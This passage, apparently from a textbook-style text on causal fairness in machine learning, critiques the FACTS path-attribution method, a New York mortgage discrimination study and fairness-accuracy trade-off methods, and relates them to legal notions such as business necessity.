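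The path contributions depend on who has experience in group 1. If everyone who would have a degree in either group has it, β contributes most, because these people need only the experience to be invited. If the people with experience are mainly those who would have a degree only in group 1, they need both α and β, and α receives a larger share. An analyst who used the original graph would find 0.12, 0.22 and 0.06 in every case. These figures add up to 0.40, as efficiency requires, so the sum would not reveal the problem. Hidden wealth can therefore change the result far more than $j$ does.

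Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, tries to deal with such hidden causes in real mortgage data. The study uses 89,465 applications from New York State in 2022, 6,744 from Black applicants and the rest from white applicants. Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white applicants. After adjustment for neighbourhood, the estimated gap is 7.9 percentage points.

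Rajamanickam separates the direct effect of race from the effect through finances by drawing financial features at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. This avoids the need to determine what a particular applicant's finances would have been as a member of the other race. The direct effect is the change in the denial rate when race changes but the features keep this distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the features shift to the distribution for Black applicants. The estimates come from a sample of 30,000 applications.

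| Effect | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

Rajamanickam assigns 2.4 of the 6.1 points to the debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the loan-to-value ratio. These figures add up to 6.1 because Rajamanickam scaled them to that total. The main split also corresponds to a single ordering, with the direct path first, so reversing the order could change the 23% share for direct discrimination.

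Rajamanickam argues that data determine both effects even if something unrecorded, such as inherited wealth, influences both finances and the lender's decision. The proof does not establish this because it equates the denial rate if everyone's finances were set to a certain level with the rate among applicants who actually have such finances. These rates differ if a hidden factor influences both finances and the decision. Finances are then a collider between race and the hidden factor. For example, a Black applicant who has little debt despite worse opportunities may have an unusually secure job that the data do not record. Comparing that person with a white applicant who has the same debt would make lenders look fairer than they are.

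The study also describes the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. The argument for this accounts for how applicants would fare as Black applicants but not for how they would fare as white applicants, which the direct effect subtracts. The estimate is better read as a direct effect that would be correct if there were no important hidden causes. According to the study's sensitivity analysis, a hidden factor associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68 could explain away the whole estimate.

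Rajamanickam inferred credit scores from interest rates when loans were approved and from the stated reasons when they were denied. The scores therefore depend partly on the decision they are used to explain, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

### When the graph itself is uncertain

Even without hidden causes, the result depends on where the analyst places each variable in the graph. In the mortgage study, the average minority share of the population is 57.7% in Black applicants' districts and 27.2% in white applicants' districts. Rajamanickam treats the district as background that comes before race and adjusts for it. But if past segregation makes the district partly a consequence of race, it belongs among the mediators. Moving it there would increase the indirect effect and reduce the direct one, as Rajamanickam acknowledges, so the same records would support a weaker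 claim of direct discrimination.

Learning the graph from data does not remove such choices, and it can add false arrows. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, warn that a spurious link to race or sex can lead to unjustified conclusions about discrimination. Real data sets rarely come with a known causal graph, so they built a test by drawing a graph over the variables of the Adult census data and generating artificial data from it. In this graph, sex and race affect income both directly and through variables such as education.

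They then made the data more realistic by adding random errors to the numerical variables, replacing 5% of the values of each categorical variable with wrong ones, and including a hidden advantage that influences education, capital gains and working hours. They used four versions of the data to test how well different methods recovered the paths from sex and race to income. Some of these methods ask a language model whether one variable causes another. The method they propose sends the model the most informative pairs of variables first, based on statistical associations and the model's confidence in earlier answers.

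Zanna and Sano report that methods guided by a language model recovered the paths at least as well as purely statistical methods. The test somewhat favours the guided methods because its graph follows earlier fairness research that may have been in a language model's training data. On an unfamiliar data set, the graph a model proposes could be wrong in ways that the data do not correct. Two auditors could run FACTS on different graphs without either getting an error message, so it is worth repeating the analysis with every graph that experts consider plausible and reporting how the contributions change.

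### Can race or sex be a cause?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu raise a more basic objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that a causal graph treats sex as a separate variable that can change on its own and then influence other things, such as a person's choice of subject. Many of these things, in their view, are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society. A part is not an effect of the whole, so an arrow from sex to these things makes no sense. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar argument about race and discrimination law.

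If they are right, asking what would happen to the same applicant in the other group may have no clear meaning. Unlike the problem with $j$, this one would not come from missing data, and no assumption about noise terms would solve it.

One reply is to replace race or sex with something narrower that we can change. For example, researchers can send employers identical applications under names typical of different groups, and the names then have an effect in the ordinary sense. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a general theory of this kind, consistent with the principle of "no causation without manipulation". The theory splits a cause into components that affect the outcome along different routes, so that future randomised trials could test claims about those routes.

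In the hiring example, one component could be how universities treat applicants from each group, which corresponds to the arrow from group to degree. Another could be how past employers treat them, which corresponds to the arrow from group to experience. α and γ both start with the arrow from group to degree, so changing how universities treat applicants would switch on both paths. The theory agrees with the older definition of path effects except where there is a recanting witness, and it gives the same reason to combine the two paths.

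Another reply is to keep the comparison at the level of groups. We can ask what the invitation rate in group 0 would be if its members had degrees as often as members of group 1, without imagining that anyone's race or sex changes. The path contributions then describe the effects of hypothetical reforms. This reading suits a policymaker, who can widen access to university but cannot change anyone's group.

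Neither reply fully answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because someone still has to decide which differences between the groups to hold fixed. They regard this as a moral question about how society should treat the groups, which drawing a graph cannot answer and may obscure. In the mortgage study, adjusting for the district means comparing Black and white applicants from similar neighbourhoods. Someone who sees segregation as part of what it means to be Black in New York would reject that comparison, even with perfect data.

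## Results on real data and the removal of paths

Pan and colleagues tested FACTS on artificial data and on real records about income, crime and health. The correct contributions can be worked out only for the artificial data. They also used the contributions from FACTS to decide which paths to remove to make a classifier fairer. This use needs more care, because removing a path usually doesn't shrink the gap by the amount of that path's contribution.

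### Artificial data with known contributions

For the accuracy test, Pan and colleagues generated data from a graph with a symmetric structure and symmetric parameters. Symmetry presumably supplies the right answer because interchangeable paths should receive equal shares. The chance of the favourable outcome is a linear function of the features in one version of the data and a non-linear function in the other. The measure of error is

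$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_p \big(\theta(p) - \Phi(p)\big)^2}{\sum_p \theta(p)^2}},$$

where $\theta(p)$ is the correct contribution of path $p$. To get a sense of the scale, suppose an analyst of the hiring example reported 0.14, 0.20 and 0.06 instead of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.06. The error would be 0.11.

The table compares FACTS with ordinary path-specific effects, which measure each path separately. Each figure is an average over five random splits of the data.

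| Data | Classifier | Separate effects | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Neural network | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Linear | XGBoost | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.01 |
| Non-linear | Neural network | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| Non-linear | XGBoost | 0.20 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.07 |

The two methods are close on the linear data, as we would expect when paths interact little. FACTS does better on the non-linear data, although the largest difference is also the least certain.

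The test shows that the fitted equations and the 100 sampled orderings are accurate enough when the analyst knows the graph, but it cannot show that all orderings should have equal weight. If the correct answer is derived from symmetry, a rule that switches some paths on before others would have a high error by definition.

### The largest paths in three data sets

Pan and colleagues took causal graphs from earlier research for Adult, which contains the census records of 48,842 people, and for a US nutrition survey of 14,704 people. For COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants, they ran a standard algorithm that infers arrows from independences in the data. They then corrected the result by hand so that race, age and gender come before juvenile offences, juvenile offences before prior crimes, and prior crimes before the current charge.

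The favourable predictions are an income above $50,000, no reoffending within two years and survival for 15 years. The favoured groups are men in Adult and white people in the other two datasets. None of the classifiers takes the protected attribute as an input, so no path goes directly from the protected attribute to the prediction. The last column of the table gives each path's contribution to accuracy, which matters later for choosing paths.

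| Data | Path from group to prediction | Contribution to gap | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | marital status | 0.116 | 0.034 |
| | weekly hours | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| | marital status, education | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| | marital status, weekly hours | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| | relationship | −0.013 | below 0.001 |
| | marital status, relationship | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| COMPAS | age | 0.109 | 0.010 |
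| | prior crimes | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| | juvenile offences, prior crimes | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| | age, juvenile offences, prior crimes | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| | age, juvenile offences | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| | age, prior crimes | −0.017 | below 0.001 |
| Nutrition | economic status | 0.0324 | 0.0039 |
| | blood pressure | 0.0126 | 0.0009 |
| | serum magnesium | 0.0081 | 0.0006 |
| | blood protein | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |
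| | sedimentation rate | 0.0060 | 0.0006 |
| | economic status, sedimentation rate | 0.0031 | 0.0009 |
| | blood cell counts | −0.0082 | below 0.0001 |

In Adult, the path through marital status alone contributes 0.116, almost as much as the sum of all six listed paths, 0.117. But the two paths that end at "relationship" are negative, and this variable overlaps heavily with marital status. It records, for example, whether someone is a husband or a wife. Adding these two paths to the 0.116 gives 0.072, so an auditor who quoted only the largest path would overstate the net effect of family circumstances.

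The arrow from sex to marital status is also somewhat doubtful. In a whole population, about as many men as women are married. If men and women differ greatly in marital status in these records, part of the reason may be who was included. In that case, changing someone's sex would not change their marital status in the way the arrow implies.

The nutrition survey shows most clearly what attributing the gap to paths adds to attributing it to features. Economic status affects the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. Ordinary Shapley values attribute 0.0318 of the gap to economic status and 0.0099 to the sedimentation rate, while asymmetric Shapley values, which put causes first, attribute 0.0355 and 0.0061. FACTS lists the path through both variables separately, at 0.0031. Adding this to the sedimentation rate gives 0.0324 for economic status and 0.0091 for the sedimentation rate,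 close to the ordinary values. Adding it to economic status instead gives 0.0355 and 0.0060, almost exactly the asymmetric values. The two feature methods therefore differ here mainly in which variable they assign the shared path's effect to.

### What can a path from race to age mean?

The largest COMPAS path runs through age, although race does not change a person's age. FACTS includes the path because it is active whichever direction the undirected edge between race and age is given. To remove the path, FACTS replaces a white defendant's age with the one that a fitted equation predicts for a non-white defendant with the same noise term. The classifier might then receive a 40-year-old's criminal record with an age of 35.

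The 0.109 is therefore the part of the gap that arises because the two groups of defendants differ in age and the classifier uses age, and it is not a causal effect of race.

The same figure could have two explanations. The local Black population might be younger than the white population, or the police might arrest young Black people more readily than young white people. In the second case, being in the data is a collider between race and age, so selecting only people with an arrest makes race and age dependent. That would be a reason to examine policing, but the FACTS table can't distinguish the two explanations because both lead to the same records.

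The path through age and prior crimes has the opposite effect, contributing −0.017, presumably because older defendants have had more time to accumulate convictions. The four paths through age add up to 0.102, or 55% of the 0.185 for all listed paths.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, by Plečko and Bareinboim, draws the same situation differently. It places age and gender among the background variables, which race does not cause, and connects them to race with a two-headed arrow. The graph does not specify which historical and social processes produced this association. The paper reports the association's effect on predictions separately, as the spurious effect, so that readers do not mistake it for a consequence of race.

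*CausalFairnessInAction*, Mahajan's 2025 paper on a software library, applies this three-way division to a new COMPAS model. The model predicts reoffending for Black defendants 32.6 percentage points more often than for white defendants. Race accounts directly for 15.4 points of this gap, prior offences for 7.1, and age and gender for 10.1. The direct part has no counterpart in the FACTS table, because the classifier of Pan and colleagues cannot use race. Excluding that part, age and gender account for 59% of the gap, similar to the 55% for age above. The agreement is encouraging but loose, since the models and groups differ.

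The two analyses of Adult appear to disagree much more. Mahajan finds a gap of 20.3 points, of which 16.5 are a direct effect of gender and only 3.9 pass through other variables. Those variables are years of education and occupation, and do not include marital status, the main path for Pan and colleagues. A model that is given gender but not marital status will tend to use gender as a proxy for it, which turns an indirect effect into a direct one. The 16.5 points are better read as the whole part of the gap that does not pass through education or occupation, although Mahajan describes them as the result of simply having the social identity of a woman.

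Mahajan's direct and indirect effects are also Shapley values, although the paper does not call them that. Each is the average of two values, one computed with the other effect off and one with it on. The spurious effect is not included in this average. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so we can't tell how stable the figures are.

### Choosing which paths to keep

To build a fairer classifier, Pan and colleagues weigh each path's contribution to the gap against its contribution to accuracy. They measure accuracy by the average probability that the classifier gives to what actually happened:

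$$U(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x) + (1-y)(1 - f(x))\,\big].$$

They divide this quantity among the paths with the same value function and the same averaging over orderings. Call the result $\Psi(p)$. The aim is to find the set $T$ of paths that minimises

$$L(T) = -\sum_{p \in T} \Psi(p) + \lambda\,\Big|\sum_{p \in T} \Phi(p)\Big|,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. The search has four steps:

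1. Start with all paths in the set.
2. Try removing each path in turn, and remove the one that leaves the lowest $L$.
3. Remember the best set so far.
4. Repeat until no paths are left, then return the best set.

With seven paths, this requires checking 28 reduced sets instead of all 128 possible sets. Pan and colleagues then train the classifier further and use $v_x(T)$ as its prediction, so a person's real group affects the prediction only through the paths that remain.

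In the nutrition survey, the search keeps every path when $\lambda = 0$ and none when $\lambda = 1$. Pan and colleagues report that at $\lambda = 0.1$ it keeps only the paths through economic status and blood cell counts. The first stays because its ratio of accuracy to gap, 0.0039/0.0324 = 0.12, exceeds $\lambda$. The second contributes almost nothing to accuracy, but it stays because its contribution of −0.0082 to the gap offsets part of the first, reducing the sum from 0.0324 to 0.0242.

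This is the odd case mentioned earlier. The absolute value in $L$ applies to the sum, so opposing effects cancel in the objective. The traineeship rule from the section on linearity is an extreme case, with contributions of 0.16 for the degree path and −0.16 for the experience path. The objective would not penalise keeping both, however large $\lambda$ is. Penalising the sum of the absolute contributions would prevent this but would leave a larger overall gap. In the nutrition example, this penalty would remove the blood cell path.

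However, the published figures do not quite support the reported selection. As long as the sum of the contributions stays positive, the objective should keep every path whose ratio exceeds $\lambda$. The ratio is 0.42 for blood protein and 0.29 for the path through economic status and sedimentation rate, so the selection at $\lambda = 0.1$ should have included both paths. Either the table or the selection contains an error, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as a finding about the survey.

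Pan and colleagues compared the resulting classifiers with two established methods. One trains a classifier against an adversary that predicts the group from the classifier's output, and the other adds a fairness constraint to the training. Path selection gave a better trade-off between accuracy and parity on COMPAS and the nutrition survey, but not on Adult. The ratios help explain this. Removing the marital status path in Adult lowers accuracy by about 0.29 per unit of gap removed, while removing the age path in COMPAS lowers it by only 0.09. Most of the Adult gap comes from the marital status path, so choosing among the other paths helps little.

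### A contribution is not a forecast

The objective $L$ adds up contributions, which relies on the assumption that removing a path removes its contribution and leaves the others unchanged. In the hiring example, the path β (group → experience → prediction) contributes 0.22 to the gap of 0.40, so under this assumption removing it would leave a gap of 0.18.

To remove a path, we send the same value along it for everybody, and the remaining gap depends on which value we choose. As we saw, the gap shrinks to 0.08 if both groups get group 0's value along β, and to 0.24 if both get group 1's. FACTS draws the value at random from the population. If the groups are of equal size, this gives the average of the two cases, a gap of 0.16, with invitation rates of 0.32 in group 1 and 0.16 in group 0.

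The table shows the same calculation for the other paths. As before, α is the path through the degree alone and γ is the path through both the degree and experience.

| Removed | Expected by subtraction | Group 0's value for all | Group 1's value for all | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| β | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| γ | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| α and β | 0.06 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

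Subtraction comes within 0.02 of the random draw in every row, but only because the groups are the same size. If group 1 made up 90% of applicants, the gap without β would be 0.22. Contributions do not depend on group sizes here, so β would still contribute 0.22 and subtraction would still predict a gap of 0.18.

The choice of substitute also changes how many people the employer invites. If the groups are the same size, the original screen invites 28% of all applicants. Removing β changes this share to 12% using group 0's value, 36% using group 1's value and 24% using the random draw. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to change something else too, which would alter the gap again.

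Removing β by random draw also means that people with identical application forms are treated differently because of their group, which could itself be unlawful. This happens because FACTS uses an applicant's actual group to work out what their experience would be with a substitute group value. Applicants with both qualifications are certain to get an invitation if they are in group 0, but those in group 1 have an average chance of two thirds, because many of them would lack experience if the substitute were 0. Applicants with only a degree have an average chance of one quarter in group 0 and no chance in group 1.

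Employers might prefer to stop asking about experience. The screen would then invite everyone with a degree, and β and γ would disappear. But the gap would still be 0.40, because degree rates are 0.80 and 0.40. The old contributions would no longer apply because the classifier would have changed, and the degree path would account for the whole gap.

These problems can mislead anyone who reads a table of contributions as a list of how much the gap could shrink if each path were removed. They do not affect the comparison with other fair classifiers, which uses the measured accuracy and gap of Pan and colleagues' final predictions.

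### Training a predictor for each removal

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, instead start by choosing which of the protected attribute's direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove. For each of the eight possible choices, they train the most accurate predictor they can find in which every removed effect is zero and every other effect is as large as it is in the true outcome.

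An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and men earn 2 units more than women with the same job grade. Men's grades are also 2 steps higher on average, and each step adds 1 unit of pay. Within each sex, grades have a variance of 1. The table covers only linear predictors and gives error as the mean squared error minus that of the best predictor.

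| Effects removed | Gap in predicted pay | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Direct | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 5 |

Removing the direct effect raises the error by 1 if we do it first and by 3 if we do it second, an average of 2. Removing the indirect effect raises it by 2 if we do it first and by 4 if we do it second, an average of 3. The order doesn't matter for the gap, but it matters for the error because two mistakes in the same direction produce a larger squared error together than the sum of their separate squared errors.

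Three effects can be removed in six orders, and Plečko and Bareinboim average over all of them. They prove that these averages are Shapley values. The players are the effects, and the value of a set is the excess error from removing it. A second Shapley value divides the change in the gap in the same way.

The causal fairness/utility ratio is the average reduction in the gap divided by the average excess error. In the pay example it is 2/2 = 1 for the direct effect and 2/3 for the indirect effect, so removing the direct effect reduces the gap more per unit of excess error.

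They applied the method to three data sets:

- Census 2018: the task is to predict the salaries of US government employees. Removing the direct effect of gender has the best ratio. The indirect effect, which runs through family status, education and work, also reduces the gap substantially but costs the most accuracy.
- COMPAS: the measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Removing the indirect effect costs about 12% of it and narrows the gap by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect costs 6% and narrows the gap by 3 points, a slightly better ratio. The direct effect is negligible.
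- Credit card defaults: the direct and spurious effects of gender are close to zero. Removing the indirect effect costs about 5% of accuracy and narrows the gap by 1.5 points.

Subtraction works much better in these experiments than in the hiring example. Plečko and Bareinboim compared the measured changes in the gap with the sizes of the effects in the original outcome, and found no statistically significant differences for Census or COMPAS. This is largely because their training conditions require each predictor to keep the remaining effects at their original size, so removing one effect changes the gap by roughly the size of that effect.

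FACTS suits an auditor who has a classifier and wants to know how much each path contributes to its gap. The other method is for a designer who has not yet chosen a classifier and wants to know how much a fairness requirement would reduce accuracy. That method needs a new predictor for every set of effects, so seven separate paths would require 128 predictors, while FACTS can explain a single classifier without retraining it.

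Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This is partly true by definition, since a constraint can never improve the best achievable accuracy on the same data. The size of the loss is more informative, and it can be small. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review, reports that removing direct effects often reduces disparities substantially with very little loss of accuracy.

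*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy can disappear if the test data do not share the bias of the training data. It cites a study that simulated fair outcomes for the test cases and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. The same concern about biased test data applies to path selection in FACTS. If managers underrate employees from group 0, a path that reproduces their prejudice will appear to contribute to accuracy.

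### Business necessity

A large contribution does not prove unlawful discrimination. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employment practice that disadvantages one group can be lawful if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer must show this, although *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* says the plaintiff must. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

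A FACTS table can help locate the part of a hiring process that produces the disparity. It is little help in assessing alternatives, since contributions do not predict the effect of a change. The eight predictors of Plečko and Bareinboim are closer to what a court needs, because each is a possible alternative with a measured gap and accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim also note that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a loss of accuracy as a justification.

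In their work on predictive and statistical parity, Plečko and Bareinboim turn business necessity into a test. Once someone has decided which effects are necessary, the test requires every other effect to be zero in the predictions and each necessary effect to be as large in the predictions as in the true outcome. An employer therefore cannot use a legitimate reason for some disparity to justify a greater one.

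They apply the test to the predictions of Northpointe, which developed COMPAS. They suppose a court allows differences due to age and gender but not direct effects of race or effects through criminal records. The table gives each effect in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Positive figures mean more actual or predicted reoffending among non-white defendants.

| Effect | True outcome | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictions |
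|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Through criminal records | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Through age and gender | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on the first two effects, which should be zero, but pass on the third, because 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2. The adjusted predictions, which Plečko and Bareinboim produced by removing the first two effects, pass on all three.

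We could extend the test to FACTS, but we would need a second table that divides the gap in the true outcome. For the hiring screen, the 0.12 that passes through degrees alone might be acceptable if degrees improve job performance to the same extent. Without data on job performance, we can't tell from this figure whether the screen gives degrees too much weight.

The results here depend mostly on the hypothetical court's decision, and Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that their choice was arbitrary. Their paper on trade-offs uses the same graph of COMPAS but recommends nearly the opposite, removing the direct and spurious effects and keeping the effect through criminal records. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) also treats prior offences as a business necessity. It considers age a protected attribute in its own right, so neither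 race nor age may affect the prediction directly.

How we read the FACTS results for COMPAS depends on which reasons for the gap we accept. If only age and gender are acceptable, the suspect paths are those that pass through criminal records and do not involve age, which contribute 0.083. If prior offences are acceptable and age is not, the suspect path is the one that goes directly from age to the prediction, which contributes 0.109. Each path's contribution is the same in both cases, but an auditor would ask for a different change to the classifier.

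Treating age as protected also creates a technical problem, because FACTS compares two groups and age is continuous. Edström and colleagues use derivatives to avoid comparing many pairs of ages. A forbidden path must have a derivative of zero, meaning that a tiny change in age has no effect along it. On an allowed path, each step must have the same derivative as in the real data. Edström and colleagues derive a condition for when a predictor can meet both requirements, and offer an adjustable compromise when none can.

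Some researchers match causal effects directly to legal categories. Rajamanickam equates the effect of race on mortgage denials through finances with disparate impact, and the direct effect with disparate treatment, which the paper describes as intentional discrimination. The second match is premature because a direct effect includes the influence of every variable missing from the data, as the Adult example showed, and doesn't establish intent.

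The law on disparate treatment can also hinder a remedy. Plečko and Bareinboim describe it as prohibiting the use of the protected attribute in a decision. But removing a path with FACTS requires knowing each applicant's group, and Plečko and Bareinboim's constrained predictors also take the protected attribute as an input. An employer who adopted either method could reduce the gap between the groups and still face a claim from an applicant whose group had counted against them.

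One cannot determine from the figures whether an effect is necessary, even when the accuracy lost by removing it is known. In the credit card example, the bank could narrow the gap by 1.5 points but would lose about 5% of its predictor's accuracy. The fictional team consults a regulatory adviser and decides to keep the unconstrained predictor, because the variables involved reflect how customers spend their money. Another regulator could require the change given the same two numbers.
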